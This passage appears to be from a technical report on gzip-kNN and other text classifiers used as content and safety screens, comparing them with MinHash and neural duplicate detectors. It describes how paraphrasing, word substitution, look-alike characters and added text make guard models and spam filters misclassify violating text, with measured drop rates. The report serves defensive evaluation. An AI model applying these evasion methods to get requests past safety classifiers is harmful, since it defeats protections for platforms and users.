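When the classifier uses 11 neighbours, it can miss even an exact copy of a harmful text if the reference set holds only one version, because the other 10 neighbours can outvote the match unless the operator also uses a distance cutoff. If the reference set holds a dozen versions from the same campaign, they can fill all 11 places.

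### Two adverts for the same watches

Imagine an online marketplace that forbids adverts for counterfeit goods. Its reference set contains this violating advert:

Replica watch**es** at low pri**ces.** Order today and we ship free.

A seller then posts a new advert with the same meaning:

Copi**es** of luxury timepie**ces** for les**s.** Buy now, delivery included.

Bold type marks runs of three or more characters that appear in both adverts. These are "ces", "es" followed by a space, and "s" followed by a full stop and a space. They have nothing to do with watches, and they save gzip only about two bytes. With gzip's built-in code table and without the wrapper, the NCD is about 0.97.

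The reference set also contains an acceptable advert: "Garden chairs for less. Buy now, delivery included." It shares a 39-character string with the new advert, from the last letter of "chairs" to the end. This match saves about 36 bytes and gives an NCD of about 0.43, so the garden chair advert is by far the nearer neighbour.

Word overlap would do no better, because the two watch adverts share no words. A trained bag-of-words classifier might still catch the new advert if it had learned from others that "luxury" and "timepieces" often occur in violating texts. An embedding would probably place the two adverts close together.

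### Copied campaigns and faster ways to find them

gzip-kNN is at its strongest with repeated templates, where the sender changes only a name, a price or a link. Finding such near-duplicates is an old problem, however, and the standard methods need much less computation.

The most common method for finding near-copies is MinHash. It divides a text into overlapping runs of words or characters, turns each run into a number with a hash function (a fixed procedure that scrambles its input), and keeps only the smallest numbers as a signature. The overlap between two signatures estimates the share of runs that the texts have in common. An index then groups similar signatures, so the program compares a new text with only a few likely matches. The 2021 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* recommends the method for web pages that are identical except for a few template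 fields.

In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) timed MinHash with such an index at 12,544 Wikipedia articles per second on a 32-core desktop processor. If all the cores were busy, each article took about 2.6 milliseconds of one core's time. Gzip-kNN, by contrast, would take about 800 milliseconds to compare a short news item with 10,000 examples.

The Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance is closer to NCD. To compute it, a program reads each text from left to right, collects the shortest string not yet in that text's set, and starts again after that string. The distance between two texts is one minus the fraction of their distinct collected strings that appear in both sets. For ababa the set is {a, b, ab}, and for babab it is {a, b, ba}, so the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.50. The set for abcefg has six single letters, and its distance from ababa is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. NCD also ranks babab as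 closer to ababa than abcefg is.

For long files, the program keeps only the smallest hashed values, as MinHash does. Raff and Nicholas (*Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, 2017) compared every pair among 4,475 files in 8.2 seconds on one core, excluding the time to build the sets. That is about 0.8 microseconds a pair, about a hundredth of what NCD took on short news items. They also report that the distance was at least as accurate as NCD on malware. Short prompts may be harder, because they produce small sets and one early edit can change where the later strings begin.

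gzip does have one advantage over MinHash with runs of words. A text of 400 characters has about 70 words and therefore 66 overlapping runs of five words. If five well-separated words each contain a typing error, 25 of the runs no longer match. The two versions then share 41 of 91 distinct runs, or 45%, and a common threshold for calling two texts duplicates is 80%. The NCD is only about 0.10. But the advantage disappears if MinHash uses runs of five characters instead, because the versions then share about 88% of them.

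Small neural networks can match texts that have been edited more heavily. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 536,000 parameters to produce similar vectors for edited versions of the same text. They tested it in 41 languages by changing up to a quarter of the words and characters and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs. In English, the network identified the right original 98.7% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a general-purpose embedding and 59.1% for MinHash. MinHash used only ten hash values in that test, so its similarity estimates were coarse and could easily tie. On 100,000 scholarly articles, MinHash used 256 hash values and had an F1 score of 0.921, compared with 0.945 for the network.

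The network also grouped 5,252 disguised spam emails into their 196 campaigns better than a hashing method did. Google has used the network as its main near-duplicate detector since December 2022. On a CPU, it processed 270 texts per second; MinHash was about 46 times as fast. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) likewise found that neural methods performed much better than hashing on old news articles with copying errors. One of their networks searched ten million articles for duplicates on a single GPU within hours.

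An operator who mainly wants to catch copies therefore has better tools than gzip-kNN.

### How much accuracy other classifiers lose

The method closest to gzip in paraphrase research is string-matching plagiarism software. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) cites a study in which such software could not reliably detect machine-paraphrased text, while embeddings and transformers did considerably better.

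Fine-tuned models can withstand ordinary paraphrasing when the label depends on the subject or general tone. In *Robust Text Classification* (2023), they remained accurate on news items, encyclopedia entries and film reviews that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased.

Losses are larger when the label depends on style. *Transforming Chatbot Text* (2025) tested six classifiers that distinguish chatbot text from human writing, after two language models rewrote the chatbot's text. Accuracy fell by 14.9% to 18.3% with GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and by 7.7% to 15.3% with BERT embeddings, which vary with context. The most robust combination still reached 90.8% accuracy. A safety classifier might lose less accuracy, because rewriting changes the style these classifiers rely on but doesn't necessarily change whether a request breaks a rule.

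*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* describes a 2025 competition on the same task, in which the organisers gave teams the code that altered the test texts. The two best teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written text, but paraphrasing and synonym replacement remained difficult, with detection rates of 60.6% and 61.3%. Inserted spaces and deleted articles were easy to handle once the teams knew about them.

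In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether paraphrasing a text changes how guard models rate it. They used a language model to paraphrase statements from ToxiGen, a hate speech research dataset, and scored every version with six guards of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Of the texts that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that the guard rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the texts confidently rated safe changed label.

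These figures overstate the loss of recall, because a text counts if even one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, 40% of texts with ten paraphrases would count. Some of the changed labels may also have been right. One supposed paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which has a different meaning. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini tends to soften sensitive content when it paraphrases, so a guard may be correct to rate the new version as safer.

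Deliberate attacks reduce accuracy far more. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), a program searched for word changes that would make each of five classifiers misclassify emails. It changed between 5% and 20% of the words in emails of about 43 words. Accuracy fell from between 47% and 89% to between 8% and 27%.

Spam filters for text messages have the same weakness. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues sent real messages to phones with spam-filtering apps, and also tested online services and downloadable models. Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam, and altered messages misled all of them. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) summarises an earlier study from the same group, which found that paraphrasing could mislead both support vector machines and models like BERT.

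Better representations of meaning help only modestly. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested systems that sort purchases into spending categories, and reported results separately for new descriptions and those that also occurred in the training data. On new descriptions in one collection, replacing word counts with sentence embeddings raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 29.2% to 34.8%. A fine-tuned transformer with 67 million parameters scored 54.0% on repeated descriptions and 29.6% on new ones. New descriptions can refer to unfamiliar products, so different wording may explain only part of that gap.

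### What gzip-kNN would probably lose

Nobody appears to have tested gzip-kNN on paraphrased text, harmful or harmless, so we have to infer how much worse it performs on such text. The closest experiment is Berchtold and colleagues' test on unfamiliar subjects, but it changed the subject and kept ChatGPT's style, which is nearly the reverse of paraphrasing.

A paraphrase removes the close match with one stored text, but the new version may still share names and phrases with other texts of the same class. gzip-kNN labelled 87.6% of AG News items correctly even though none of them was in the reference set. Its recall on paraphrased violations should therefore fall to roughly its recall on violations that have no close match. If c is the share of violating texts that are near-copies of stored ones:

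overall recall = c × (recall on near-copies) + (1 − c) × (recall on new wording)

Suppose the screen catches 98% of near-copies and, as on the hope-speech tweets, about two-thirds of other violations. If 70% of violations are near-copies, overall recall is 89%. If authors start rephrasing and that share drops to 20%, recall falls to 73%.

The fall is much steeper for a screen with a strict distance cutoff, which catches little except near-copies. Its recall would fall from 69% to 20%. A fine-tuned classifier also loses accuracy, but it can keep a low false positive rate without depending on close copies.

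### Four remedies and their limits

Normalising characters is the least demanding remedy. Before compressing a text, the program converts capitals to lower case, removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. In the phishing experiments, the five classifiers correctly labelled between 39% and 78% of one set of altered emails after this cleaning. In the 2025 competition, look-alike letters also remained hard to handle without this step, even for teams that had the code for making the changes.

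Cleaning can destroy evidence. Rao and colleagues' program keeps only words made entirely of letters, so it would discard a disguised word containing a digit instead of restoring the original word. A rule that turns Cyrillic letters into similar Latin ones would damage genuine Russian text. The program must also clean the reference set in the same way, and cleaning does not help it detect a paraphrase.

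In *Evaluating the Impact of Information Distortion on Normalized Compression Distance*, Granados, Cebrián and colleagues (2007) altered words in classic English books and used NCD to group the books. Altering the most frequent words harmed the grouping least. But those words include negations such as "not", which a screen for short prompts needs to keep.

To deal with added text, the program cuts a long message into overlapping pieces and compares each piece with the reference set. If pieces of 400 characters start every 200 characters, one of them will contain at least three-quarters of a copied 400-character text, unless the copy is right at an edge of the message. *Analysis and study on text representation* (2012), a thesis on NCD, combined such segmentation with word removal to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' network also did better on news articles when it compared pieces instead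 of whole texts, partly because one copy was often much longer than the other.

A message of 4,000 characters has 19 such pieces, so the screen makes 19 times as many comparisons, although each is shorter. It also has 19 chances to raise a false alarm. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the whole message has a chance of about 1.9%. A violation that depends on the whole message, such as a request spread over several paragraphs, may not show up in any single piece.

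Adding rephrased examples to the reference set widens its coverage, and a language model can write them cheaply. However, gzip can match only the strings in those versions, and the next person to write a violating text may choose other words. Ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 violating examples would add about 0.8 seconds to every check. Someone would also have to confirm that paraphrases with softer wording still break the rule.

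A fine-tuned model can learn more from such examples. Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guards, without new human labels, to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the average rate of changed labels fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The guards also became more consistent on unsafe texts in unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, but three of the six became less consistent on safe texts in those styles.

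Consistency alone is a poor goal, because a guard that rates everything safe never changes its label. One version of the training, which used the average score as the target, pushed the guards toward doing this and lowered their accuracy. Salman and colleagues found that spam filters trained on altered messages became robust to similar alterations but remained much weaker against a different kind, such as look-alike characters.

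The last remedy is a second classifier that classifies texts by meaning. An ordinary cascade would send it only the texts that gzip-kNN flags, but to catch paraphrases it also has to check the ones that gzip-kNN passes. Salman and colleagues' best defence was similar. Several different models checked each message, and a minority of them could flag it. This caught more altered spam but also raised more false alarms.

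With that arrangement, gzip-kNN saves almost no computation. If 0.1% of traffic violates policy and 70% of the violations are near-copies, catching the copies first reduces the second classifier's workload by only 0.07%. gzip-kNN could still catch copies of a newly discovered template until the operator retrains the second classifier, but MinHash can do that too.
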